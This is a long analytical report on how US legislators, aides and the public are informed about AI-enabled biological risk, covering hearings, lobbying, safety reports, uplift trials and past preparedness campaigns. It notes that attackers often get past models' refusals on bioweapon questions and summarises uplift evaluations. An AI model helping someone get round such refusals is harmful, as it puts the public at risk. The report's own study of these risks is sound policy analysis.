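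Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial was the kind of large comparison both had wanted. Its models were about a year newer than the ones Casagrande had worried about, yet beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it. Casagrande had also predicted that the next year's models would make few enough errors to support a scientific project with many steps. That forecast was too early, because the trial's transcripts show that bad advice from mid-2025 models still misled people planning the DNA task.

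Casagrande was probably right about the direction, given how much AI helped novices with written questions and how Anthropic described its 2026 models. All the trial's participants were beginners, so it can't test Casagrande's claim that models could help an experienced scientist with unfamiliar parts of the work.

Titus's question about the internet has turned out to be the right one, because the answer was very different for work at a desk than for work in a laboratory. But senators would have had to wait more than two years for that answer.

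### Hearings and roundtables

Hearings are the most visible way for Congress to learn about AI and biology. Pannu (2025), a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explained uplift to members at a House hearing on 17 December 2025. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu also separated the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, and said that the design tools still had significant limitations. Pannu's five recommendations included a law on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

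Pannu cited the Virology Capabilities Test, on which some models beat experts, but did not cite any trial that measured what people managed to do with a model's answers. The largest such trial had not yet been published. Pannu also told members that the latest language models refuse questions about making biological weapons. Companies train them to refuse, but skilled attackers often got past those safeguards.

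Another witness, McKnight, came from a company that develops tools to detect biological threats. In excerpts published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early warning signs of AI-enabled misuse, and McKnight described the company's own system for analysing DNA in samples from places like airports. The answer was relevant and may well have been accurate, but members would have needed another witness to compare the system with alternatives.

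Outside groups can shape a hearing before it begins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) suggests topics and witnesses to committees. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose members have included Titus and Senator Todd Young, seems to have had more influence. *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, credits the commission with turning the slogan "biotech is strategic" into a legislative checklist. Legis1 reports that the House Science Committee has since asked agencies whether they followed the commission's recommendations. Agencies have no product to sell, but they have had fewer specialists to answer such questions since the federal staff cuts.

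A House Oversight subcommittee held a much broader roundtable in April 2026. AP reported questions about pornographic deepfakes, the war with Iran and AI's energy use, but none about biological weapons. Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He urged the government to fund safety research but, in this exchange, gave members no reason to share his view.

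### The letter on DNA orders

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress in an open letter to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to screen orders, check that customers are legitimate and keep records. Nobel laureates, former national security officials and executives of DNA companies also signed the letter. The Foundation for American Innovation, which co-organised it, reproduces the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

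The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and described the loss of knowledge barriers as "a real possibility". The headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) made the stronger claim that the executives had warned that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons.

Later that month, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited the open letter when it wrote to the White House science office about the danger that attackers could use AI to develop pathogens. Expert advice often reaches agencies this way, through a senator's footnote. An aide who receives it secondhand should read the original, because qualifications such as "genuinely mixed" are easily lost in the retelling.

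The AI executives asked for a law that would regulate DNA companies but not their own models. Many of the largest DNA companies already screen orders, so a law would mainly add costs for competitors that don't. VnEconomy's *Hàng loạt CEO AI kêu gọi luật chống lại vũ khí* reports the objection that strict rules could create difficulties for biotechnology start-ups.

These interests don't make screening a bad idea. Titus, though wary of overreaction, saw good reason to improve it in 2023, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of a book criticising exaggerated claims about AI, signed the letter too. Scientists and governments had argued for screening long before chatbots existed.

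### Researchers, fellows and chatbots

The Congressional Research Service, whose analysts work for Congress, is the closest thing Congress has to an official source of education on AI and biological risk. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in mid-November, covers recent events and lists options for Congress without recommending any. For example, it explains that the White House released its overdue policy on DNA screening on 5 November. The policy applies to recipients of federal life sciences funding, and Congress could put it into law or write a different one.

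The service's neutrality makes the brief less useful as a guide to the evidence. The brief describes how some people worry about misuse and others play down what AI can do in biology, but it doesn't indicate which side has better evidence. It mentions uplift in one sentence and cites no laboratory trial. An aide who read only the brief would not learn that most beginners using 2025 models failed in the laboratory, or that Anthropic considers its newer models more dangerous.

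Many offices rely on outside expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, which place technology specialists in Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for mid-career conservative staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond of the foundation says congressional staff increasingly arrive with no direction except that their boss wants to do something on AI.

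Companies also brief Congress directly. Transformer argues that these briefings fill a gap in Congress's technical knowledge, and inevitably suit the companies' interests.

Some policymakers also get information from AI chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, which advises companies on Washington. In the survey, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put AI on a par with experts and web searches. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds that the sample included "key opinion formers", so some respondents may not have worked in government. The published results don't show how many respondents asked AI about biology, or whether they checked the answers.

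*Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) is an interview with Aubrey Wilson, whose nonprofit POPVOX Foundation trains congressional staff to use AI. Wilson says AI use in Congress is uneven. The House has approved Claude, but the Senate has not. Some members have banned AI from their offices, and many staff have never written a prompt. Neither chamber's technology office has provided much training.

Wilson found that staff at large briefings were often too uncomfortable to ask their real questions, so the foundation now visits one office at a time. That format would also be good for teaching about biological risk. Staff need to know, for instance, how often the answers from the model they use are guesses. They should also be careful when they ask a chatbot about the risks of AI, because the chatbot's maker has an interest in the answer.

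### Advisers with a stake

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. Not all of this was about AI, and very little of it can have been about biology. But the companies can afford to visit every relevant congressional office, which a university virologist can't afford to do.

Even the experts outside the companies are not fully independent of one another. The Foundation for American Innovation trains congressional staff, co-organised the DNA letter and employs Hammond, one of the two main experts in Transformer's article. The letter's signatories include two cofounders of Sentinel Bio, which helped fund Active Site's trial, and the director of the centre where Pannu works. Another signatory, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, had testified at a House hearing on biotechnology, according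 to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

This isn't improper in a small field, but an aide who hears the same view from a fellow, a witness and a think tank could mistake it for three independent confirmations.

Critics disagree about which way the bias runs. Some suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger so that the government will write rules that keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at Atkinson's think tank, told Miller that the 2023 forum had discussed whether such motives lay behind the alarm about AI. Other participants said that the group quickly rejected the idea, but it included representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had an interest in rejecting it.

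Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had the opposite complaint. Several people at the forum put the probability of doom at zero, and Russell said that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. His claim is hard to check because the only account of the answers comes from participants. The belief could also have led to the financial interest, since people who think AI is safe are more willing to invest in it. Russell was not neutral either, having helped lead the call for a six-month pause in AI development.

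The main reply to both complaints is that few people outside the companies have the knowledge. The companies can test their models without safeguards, and they see attempts at misuse that nobody else sees. They also employ many of the people who understand AI best, at salaries that Congress couldn't match. If Congress refused to listen to anyone with a stake, it would know less about the newest models than it does now.

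Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. Critics object to the fellows' links with the technology industry. A congressional office could reduce this problem by asking its fellow who pays the stipend and assigning questions about that funder's interests to someone else.

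Staff can also give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. When people campaigning for an urgent new law say the evidence is mixed, that admission is more credible than their call for urgency.

### Expertise that belongs to Congress

Kosar also asked why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise when it could hire experts itself. Congress used to do so through the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. The office produced some 750 reports, about 33 a year. Committee leaders requested them, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators oversaw the work. Some reports were quick responses to a question, while others were long studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

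When it closed, the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. That is slightly less than the $48.5 million that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the office and now leads the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million today.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team that serves as a partial replacement. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full substitute.

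A new office would be too slow if it worked mainly through long reports. Germany's parliament kept its technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Transformer presents this as quick, and it was for a parliament, but a six-month-old account of what AI can do in a laboratory may already be wrong. Long studies would better suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how to screen DNA orders without delaying research.

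In-house experts would also need evidence from others, because companies would still control access to models without safeguards and agencies would control the classified findings. Congress's own investigators can test public chatbots, but they would find it much harder to run a laboratory trial like Active Site's. In-house staff could be most useful in judging the evidence others bring. Kosar describes the role as a broker's, helping legislators understand "what they're not being told". Someone in that role could have told senators in 2023 that RAND had already begun the comparison Titus was asking for.

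The old office's record only partly supports the proposal. The number of reports it wrote shows that it was productive, but not that members who read them had more accurate views. Its closure also shows how easily Congress can get rid of its own experts. Kosar says few politicians want to argue for more staff because voters often assume Congress is overstaffed.

A sensible first step, much smaller than a new office, would be for the Congressional Research Service to add a dated page on the important trials to its existing brief. Two or three specialists could keep the page current and answer calls from staff. If Congress later paid for a larger office, the specialists could join it.

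### Teaching two parties

In 2024, a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Such agreement has since become rarer. In June 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, classified the views of 256 members of Congress on AI, based on their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15% of the members in each party seemed to hold the view most common in the other.

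NOTUS acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. When the reporter asked members to check their labels, about a dozen Democrats' labels changed from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. Penta found a similar gap between the parties among candidates in the June primaries. On its scale from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it), Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34.

A Republican majority organised the December 2025 hearing on AI and biology, and senior Democrats objected to it. Pallone (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, expressed "very real concerns" about AI and bioweapons, but asked why the committee was examining hypothetical threats during a measles outbreak. In an opening statement there, Clarke (2025) doubted that members could take a bipartisan effort on AI risk seriously when the president was trying to punish states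 for regulating AI. The committee's published excerpts quote only Republican members, so people who relied on them would not have known about the dispute.

Members of both parties have supported screening orders for synthetic DNA. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill that would require it. Anyone briefing Congress therefore shouldn't assume that members' general attitudes to AI predict their views on pathogens.

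The survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues gives more detail on where the parties differ. The legislators answered in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the smaller differences between the parties in the table mean little.

| View of state legislators | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
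| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

The parties largely agreed that AI carries risks, but not on what the government should do. Support for increasing the government's own AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans, which is another obstacle to rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment.

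Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators whom they would listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. A company scientist might therefore have more influence with Republicans, and a federal official with Democrats. Academics were the most promising source for both parties. Democrats ranked them somewhat higher in general, but the parties ranked them about equally on specific questions of ethics or security.

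Two bills in Colorado fit this finding. In 2021, no academics testified on a bill about AI in insurance, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it than for the insurance bill. The bills differed in many other ways, including which industries opposed them, so the academics may not be the reason. Trust in academics may also have changed since then, with the parties now fighting over vaccines and research funding.

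A university scientist still seems the best choice to lead a briefing on AI and biological risk, preferably at the invitation of one member from each party. The scientist should give both parties the same material, disclose any funding from AI companies or campaigning donors, and make no recommendation on any bill. Democrats may ask, as Pallone did, why they should worry about AI when measles is spreading. The scientist could reply that some defences, such as early detection of outbreaks, help against both natural and engineered diseases.

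The study also found that state legislators agreed most easily when the problem was vague, and Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness may be a good strategy for getting a first law passed. It would be a poor way to teach, because everyone in a mixed audience can agree that AI "poses biological risks" without learning how large they are. The scientist has to be specific, even if members then disagree about what to do next.

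## The International AI Safety Report as a briefing for non-specialists

A scientist who briefs members of Congress may get an hour, so their aides will need something reliable to read afterwards. The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious candidate. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, called for the series of reports, and the UK commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It describes their capabilities, their risks and possible ways to manage those risks, but it doesn't recommend policies.

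### Who writes it and who backs it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. A team of more than 30 people writes it. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. About 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies, an advisory panel and a group of senior researchers then reviewed a full draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies, so AI developers could comment on the evidence about their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

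Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a member of the panel. The list includes China, India and the UK, but not the United States. That absence could make US policymakers less receptive to the report, although many of its writers and advisers work at American universities.

Nominating a panel member also commits a government to very little. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so any of them can disown a sentence in it. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow, but it makes it awkward for a government to reject the summary later.

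### Three lengths for three kinds of reader

The full 2026 report runs to about 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Each section on a risk opens with a box of key points and ends with the gaps in the evidence and the choices facing policymakers. An aide could read the seven-page section on biological and chemical risks in a lunch break. The three-page executive summary covers the whole report and has three sentences on biological and chemical risks.

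Between editions, the team publishes shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and a few of the risks they affect. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. Both focus on what has changed, so a newcomer would still need to start with the full report.

### Biological and chemical risk from 2025 to 2026

| Edition | Main point about biological risk | Important new evidence | How it expresses doubt |
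|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Models can write plans that experts prefer to those of people with PhDs | OpenAI's tests of its o1 model | Nobody has published tests of novices doing laboratory work with AI |
| October 2025 update | AI could soon help users develop weapons | A virology test, and companies' decisions to add safeguards | The evidence is "limited and contested" |
| February 2026 | AI can supply and tailor relevant information | A trial that found substantial help, against earlier ones that found little or none | Evidence of real-world uplift is "mixed" |

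The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* relied heavily on results from one company, OpenAI. In its tests, expert graders preferred o1's plans to those of people with PhDs 72% of the time, and its laboratory instructions 80% of the time. OpenAI raised its own rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium. The 2025 edition noted that OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and that a novice might not be able to carry out even a good plan. It also described nuclear and radiological risks as lower.

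By October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) could cite a model that had beaten 94% of experts on virology questions, as well as decisions by three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released models with stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people make CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind had added protections after one of its models set off an early warning.

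In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added more evidence on design tools, citing research that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the best tools had high potential for misuse and were free for anyone to download. They acknowledge that evaluators have studied chemical risks less than biological ones.

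*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia scientist, describes the year between the report's two editions as "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. The report's own claims changed less. On weapons planning, the 2025 edition was arguably bolder, because it stated outright that models could improve on experts' plans. The biggest change was in how AI companies behaved, and they acted without proof, on a suspicion they couldn't dismiss.

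### What the summary leaves out

The full text of the 2026 edition reports that one recent study found AI without safeguards gave "substantial assistance", compared with the internet alone, on harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none. It adds that these studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and went out of date quickly. An asterisk marks the reference for the positive study as coming from an AI company. The reference is the same Anthropic document that the report cites for the company's decision on Claude Opus 4.

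The executive summary leaves out these studies, and with them the only experiments that measured whether people did better with AI. It accurately states that AI can provide information about developing weapons, that several developers added safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices, and that it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still hinder attackers.

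Someone who reads only the summary could also easily mistake the companies' cautious "could not exclude" for a finding that novices can now make weapons. A company might be unable to exclude a danger because its tests suggested one, because the tests were inconclusive, or because it ran no tests. The full text adds that Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold.

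The October update has a similar problem. Its key points state flatly that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". Two pages later, the biology section finds only that AI "could soon assist" users and reports significant debate about whether current systems would give realistic attackers much help.

News coverage can simplify the message further. The 2026 edition's list of developments states that AI's scientific abilities have "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. Transformer reported that they had "heightened the threat", which is a different claim because concern can rise without any change in the threat.

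The summary could have covered the evidence it left out in one more sentence, such as "Small studies disagree about whether AI helps novices more than the internet does." That would be more useful to a policymaker than knowing what several companies couldn't rule out.

### A government's own test results

The International AI Safety Report summarises other people's research, while the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mostly presents the institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as an accessible summary meant to "cut through hype and misinformation" and calls the institute's work "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The government therefore wants the report to make Britain look good as well as inform people.

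The results are much more specific than anything in the International AI Safety Report's summary. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, using either AI or the internet alone. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), and even the low end of that range is a large effect.

The figure is still easy to misunderstand because, like the headline figure from the desk study of novices, it compares odds rather than success rates. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, odds 4.7 times higher would mean about 34% succeeded with it, which is 3.4 times as many. If half succeeded without AI, about 82% would succeed with it, which is less than twice as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost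 five times more likely", which would be about right only if success without AI were rare.

Readers could misread percentages in the UK AI Security Institute's report, which finds that models exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%. The institute gives that baseline as 38% in biology, so a model 60% better would score about 61%, not 98%.

Writing instructions is also different from following them. The institute graded the instructions against a checklist and tested only some of them in a laboratory. According to Transformer, the institute also found in internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. That could be true even if very few novices succeeded, so it doesn't contradict the Active Site trial.

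The institute acknowledges that its report is not a forecast and may underestimate the most that models can do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) adds that the results come from "controlled tests, not real-world use". The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret, which is sensible but means that outsiders can't repeat the tests.

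The two reports are not entirely independent. The institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, though Bengio's writers control its content.

The Federation of American Scientists takes a third approach in its 2026 papers on AI and biological risk. Its roundtable summary attributes views to groups of participants, as it did with the disagreement over language models and design tools. A newcomer can see that experts disagree and roughly why. But "several participants" doesn't indicate how good their evidence is, since a view that ten people share could rest on one weak study.

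An aide could read all three in an afternoon. The federation's summary is the best introduction to the disagreement, the British report has the clearest numbers, and the biological section of the International AI Safety Report is the best guide to how the studies relate to one another.

### How people read words like "likely"

The biological sections of the 2025 and 2026 editions express doubt almost entirely in words, such as "substantial uncertainty" and "some experts argue". Neither gives a probability that AI will contribute to an attack. The 2026 edition includes AI capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but none of them appears in the biology section.

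The UN's climate panel tried to make such words precise. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" means at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that the probabilities people thought these terms conveyed differed from the official meanings, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

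Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014). People generally took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term.

If the same happens with AI risk, policymakers will be too complacent about dangers described as "very likely" and too alarmed about those described as "very unlikely". Words are particularly unhelpful for rare disasters. The climate panel's scale has one term, "exceptionally unlikely", for everything from 0% to 1%, which would cover the whole 200-fold range of typical first estimates in the outbreak survey.

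Some officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

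Van der Linden was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, so its reliance on words rather than numbers is a little surprising. One good reason to use words is that a number can make weak evidence look precise. But the report could give the numbers from the studies it cites without inventing a probability of attack.

These experiments tested members of the public on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Legislative staff might react differently to a range for biological risk, particularly one wide enough to include both help and harm from AI.

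### One sentence, rewritten

The 2026 edition states that controlled studies and benchmarks suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", but that larger studies need to confirm this. Many policymakers would want to quote this sentence, but it doesn't quantify the extra assistance, and "assistance" could mean a better written plan or a finished piece of laboratory work.

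Those two meanings need different numbers. For written instructions, the British result of 4.7 times the odds supports the word "substantially". For laboratory work, the best public evidence is the 153-person trial that Active Site describes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which came out after the report's evidence had closed. A version about laboratory work could read:

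A 2025 trial measured how access to AI changed the share of beginners who completed a demanding set of laboratory tasks. The estimated change was between −10 and +7 percentage points (95% interval). Confidence in this range is moderate for the models tested and low for models of December 2026.

The statement of confidence indicates how far readers can trust the result beyond the people and models in the trial, which the range can't show. Confidence is only moderate even for the tested models because there has been just one trial of this size.

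The new sentence is longer and duller than the original, and a legislator is less likely to repeat it in a speech. A presenter could say "we don't yet know whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory" and print the full sentence underneath. Budescu and colleagues' results suggest that the numbers should stay beside the claim rather than in a table at the back.

### Whether policymakers read these reports

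There seems to be no published study of how many policymakers have read the International AI Safety Report or whether it made their views more accurate. Its organisers did present it to governments. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced that the findings would inform discussions at that month's AI summit in India. Bengio told Transformer that summits helped countries coordinate informally, but he did not expect this one to produce treaties.

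Australia's industry department has put the report by Bengio and colleagues on its website and names the country's panel member there. The page gives the publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early, which makes the evidence look even older than it is. The UK government says it will use the Trends Report to inform policy and its dealings with AI companies. These examples show that governments distribute the reports and find them useful to cite, but not that anyone has learned from them. The research on Congress described earlier found that offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold.

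In a simple experiment, the secretariat could randomly give some legislative aides the executive summary and others the seven-page section, then ask both groups whether studies agree that AI helps novices more than the internet does. The summary doesn't contain the answer, so the comparison would show how many aides who read only the summary guess wrongly, and in which direction.

### A yearly report in a fast-moving field

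The International AI Safety Report largely accepts the most obvious criticism of it, that it is out of date when it appears. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the next month, OpenAI announced results for o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking people to read the risk assessments with this in mind.

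The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its evidence is now at least a year old. It reports that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Models now often finish jobs that would take a person a day or more.

On biology, the delay can make the report overstate or understate the danger. The 2026 edition mentions a study of novices that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, but the study's results weren't yet available. People who rely on that edition therefore miss both the Active Site trial and Anthropic's more worrying statements about its 2026 models.

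In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl presented the Key Updates as their answer to this problem. The first update, in October, informed policymakers of the virology result and the companies' new safeguards about four months before the next full edition did. But publishing faster leaves less time for review. The October update's acknowledgements name five people for their feedback, while 48 organisations reviewed the 2026 edition. More reviewers might have caught the mismatch between the October update's box and its text.

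Some delay is also unavoidable when evidence depends on slow laboratory trials. The updates can report results sooner, but they cannot make the trials faster. Even a weekly update could not have reported how much 2026 models help beginners in the laboratory if nobody had measured it.

The UN's scientific panel on AI released a newer assessment, still preliminary, in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven broad subjects in the report, from the economy and agriculture to human rights and child safety, a much wider scope than the safety report's. The panel described the same evidence dilemma, but Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so an aide shouldn't count the two reports as fully independent opinions.

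## Earlier public campaigns on unconventional weapons and the limits of disclosure

Most people will never read an international scientific assessment, so a public programme has to reach them some other way. Governments have run such programmes on other dangers. In 2003 the United States told households how to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and in 2004 the UK posted emergency advice to every home. Critics feared that such campaigns would frighten or bore people. Teaching about AI and weapons carries a further risk, because the audience might include an attacker.

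### Ready and the rush for duct tape

In early February 2003 the US government raised its terrorism alert level, and officials advised households to keep duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against chemical or biological agents. Shoppers soon emptied the shelves at some hardware stores. People across the country were already joking about the tape when the Department of Homeland Security launched Ready, a campaign on preparing for attacks and other emergencies, on 19 February.

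In the launch announcement, the White House (2003) said the campaign would reduce fear by giving people specific things to do. They should store three days' food and water, flashlights, a battery-powered radio, a first aid kit, medicines, and tape and sheeting for future use. According to CIDRAP News' *National ad campaign urges Americans to prepare for terrorist threats* (2003), the Department of Homeland Security advertised on television, radio and billboards and in print, and offered a free brochure. Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, got a laugh at the launch by telling people to stash the tape but not use it.

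Officials had recommended a cheap product and people bought it, so it would be unfair to call the rush for tape a panic. *Duct Tape Risk Communication* (2003), a column posted on the day of the launch, assumed that the tape would usually do little good in an attack but saw little harm in the advice. Having something to do might keep people from running into the street or driving into a traffic jam. Ridge's insistence on "future" use suggests the real problem was that some people had not understood when a sealed room would help.

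Nobody can say with confidence whether the Ready campaign left people better prepared. Government Executive's *Success of Homeland Security ad campaign won’t be easy to measure* (2003) quoted an evaluator at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) who said that in most such campaigns "evaluation is an afterthought". The evaluator said the department would need data from both before and after the launch.

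The Harvard School of Public Health surveyed 1,007 adults in late March 2003, a month after Ready launched. Fewer than four in ten had duct tape and plastic sheeting, and fewer than three in ten had made an evacuation plan. Without matching figures from January, these results can't show what the campaign achieved. The interviews also began just after the invasion of Iraq, when many people would have been thinking about attacks anyway.

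The Department of Homeland Security's own figures measured reach. By September 2004 the Ready website had received more than 1.8 billion "hits", according to the department's *Fact Sheet* (2004). That is about six for every American, but one visit to a web page can produce dozens of hits. A more informative and much less impressive figure is the 3.4 million brochures people had requested or downloaded, about one for every 85 Americans. *Beyond Duct Tape* (Carafano, 2005) compared the campaign to the "duck and cover" drills of the 1950s and called the advertising ineffective. That may be right, but the published figures can't show whether the advertising worked.

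### A booklet for 25 million homes

From late July 2004 the British government sent a 22-page booklet, *Preparing for Emergencies*, to every household. The Independent reported that the campaign cost £8 million and covered 25 million homes, or 32p each. Government officials wrote the booklet with the emergency services, MI5 and the chief medical officer. It contained first aid advice, contact numbers and tips such as keeping tinned food, bottled water and batteries, according to BBC News' *Terror advice pamphlet unveiled* (2004). IFSEC Insider's *Preparing for disaster* (2004) noted that its main instruction was to go indoors, stay there and follow the news ("Go In, Stay In, Tune In").

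The government did not want to frighten people. According to *New guidance launched*, it stressed that it had no specific warning of an attack and was responding to public demand for advice. It wanted people to read the booklet, keep it handy and carry on with life. Durodié (2004) argued in *They warn too much* that the booklet had backfired by feeding public cynicism. An academic interviewed by Times Higher Education thought many people would mistake it for junk mail.

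The prediction about junk mail was more accurate. Hildebrand and Bleetman (2007), in *Comparative Study Illustrating Difficulties Educating the Public to Respond to Chemical Terrorism*, gave a questionnaire to 100 people in Birmingham and Jerusalem. Only 33% of the British respondents recalled reading their government's booklet. In Israel, where the government had also issued protective equipment against chemical weapons, 22% recalled reading theirs. The sample was small, but another questionnaire found a similar lack of interest among 116 people in positions of authority at British agencies, schools and civic groups. Just over half claimed to have read the booklet, and 59% felt at the same level of risk after reading it.

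Hildebrand and Bleetman also asked people what they would do if an attacker contaminated them with a chemical. About half thought it best to go to a hospital, where they could contaminate staff and other patients. Official doctrine was for specialist teams to decontaminate people at the scene, but the teams would take more than an hour to arrive, which is a long time for frightened people to wait. Hildebrand and Bleetman concluded that hospitals should prepare for people who turn up unannounced. Planning for what people are likely to do can be easier than persuading them to act differently.

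Twenty years later, most people in the UK don't remember any such advice. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* found that 68% of adults expected more emergencies over the next ten years. According to Influence's *Emergency preparedness* (2026), 74% believed that effective ways to prepare exist, but only 13% felt well prepared and 69% recalled no information about how to prepare. These people are already concerned, so a more alarming leaflet would be the wrong response.

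### Whether advance information frightens people

Researchers have tested advice on unconventional attacks more carefully than governments have. Rogers, Amlôt and Rubin, in *The Impact of Communication Materials on Public Responses to a Radiological Dispersal*, studied how people in and around outer London would respond to a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material. In 2007 they showed three focus groups, 22 people in all, a mock newspaper article and television reports. In the story, a bomb explodes and officials tell people to shelter indoors, and later to resume normal life. Weeks afterwards, an "independent scientist" disputes the official advice to return to the cleaned-up area.

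Participants knew little about radiation and were frightened of it. Some would have fled even if they were outside the affected zone, or collected their children from school against official advice. Others would have avoided the treatment centre for fear that other people would contaminate them. Participants also wanted to know the reasons for the advice. One couldn't see what good a shower would do after breathing in radioactive smoke.

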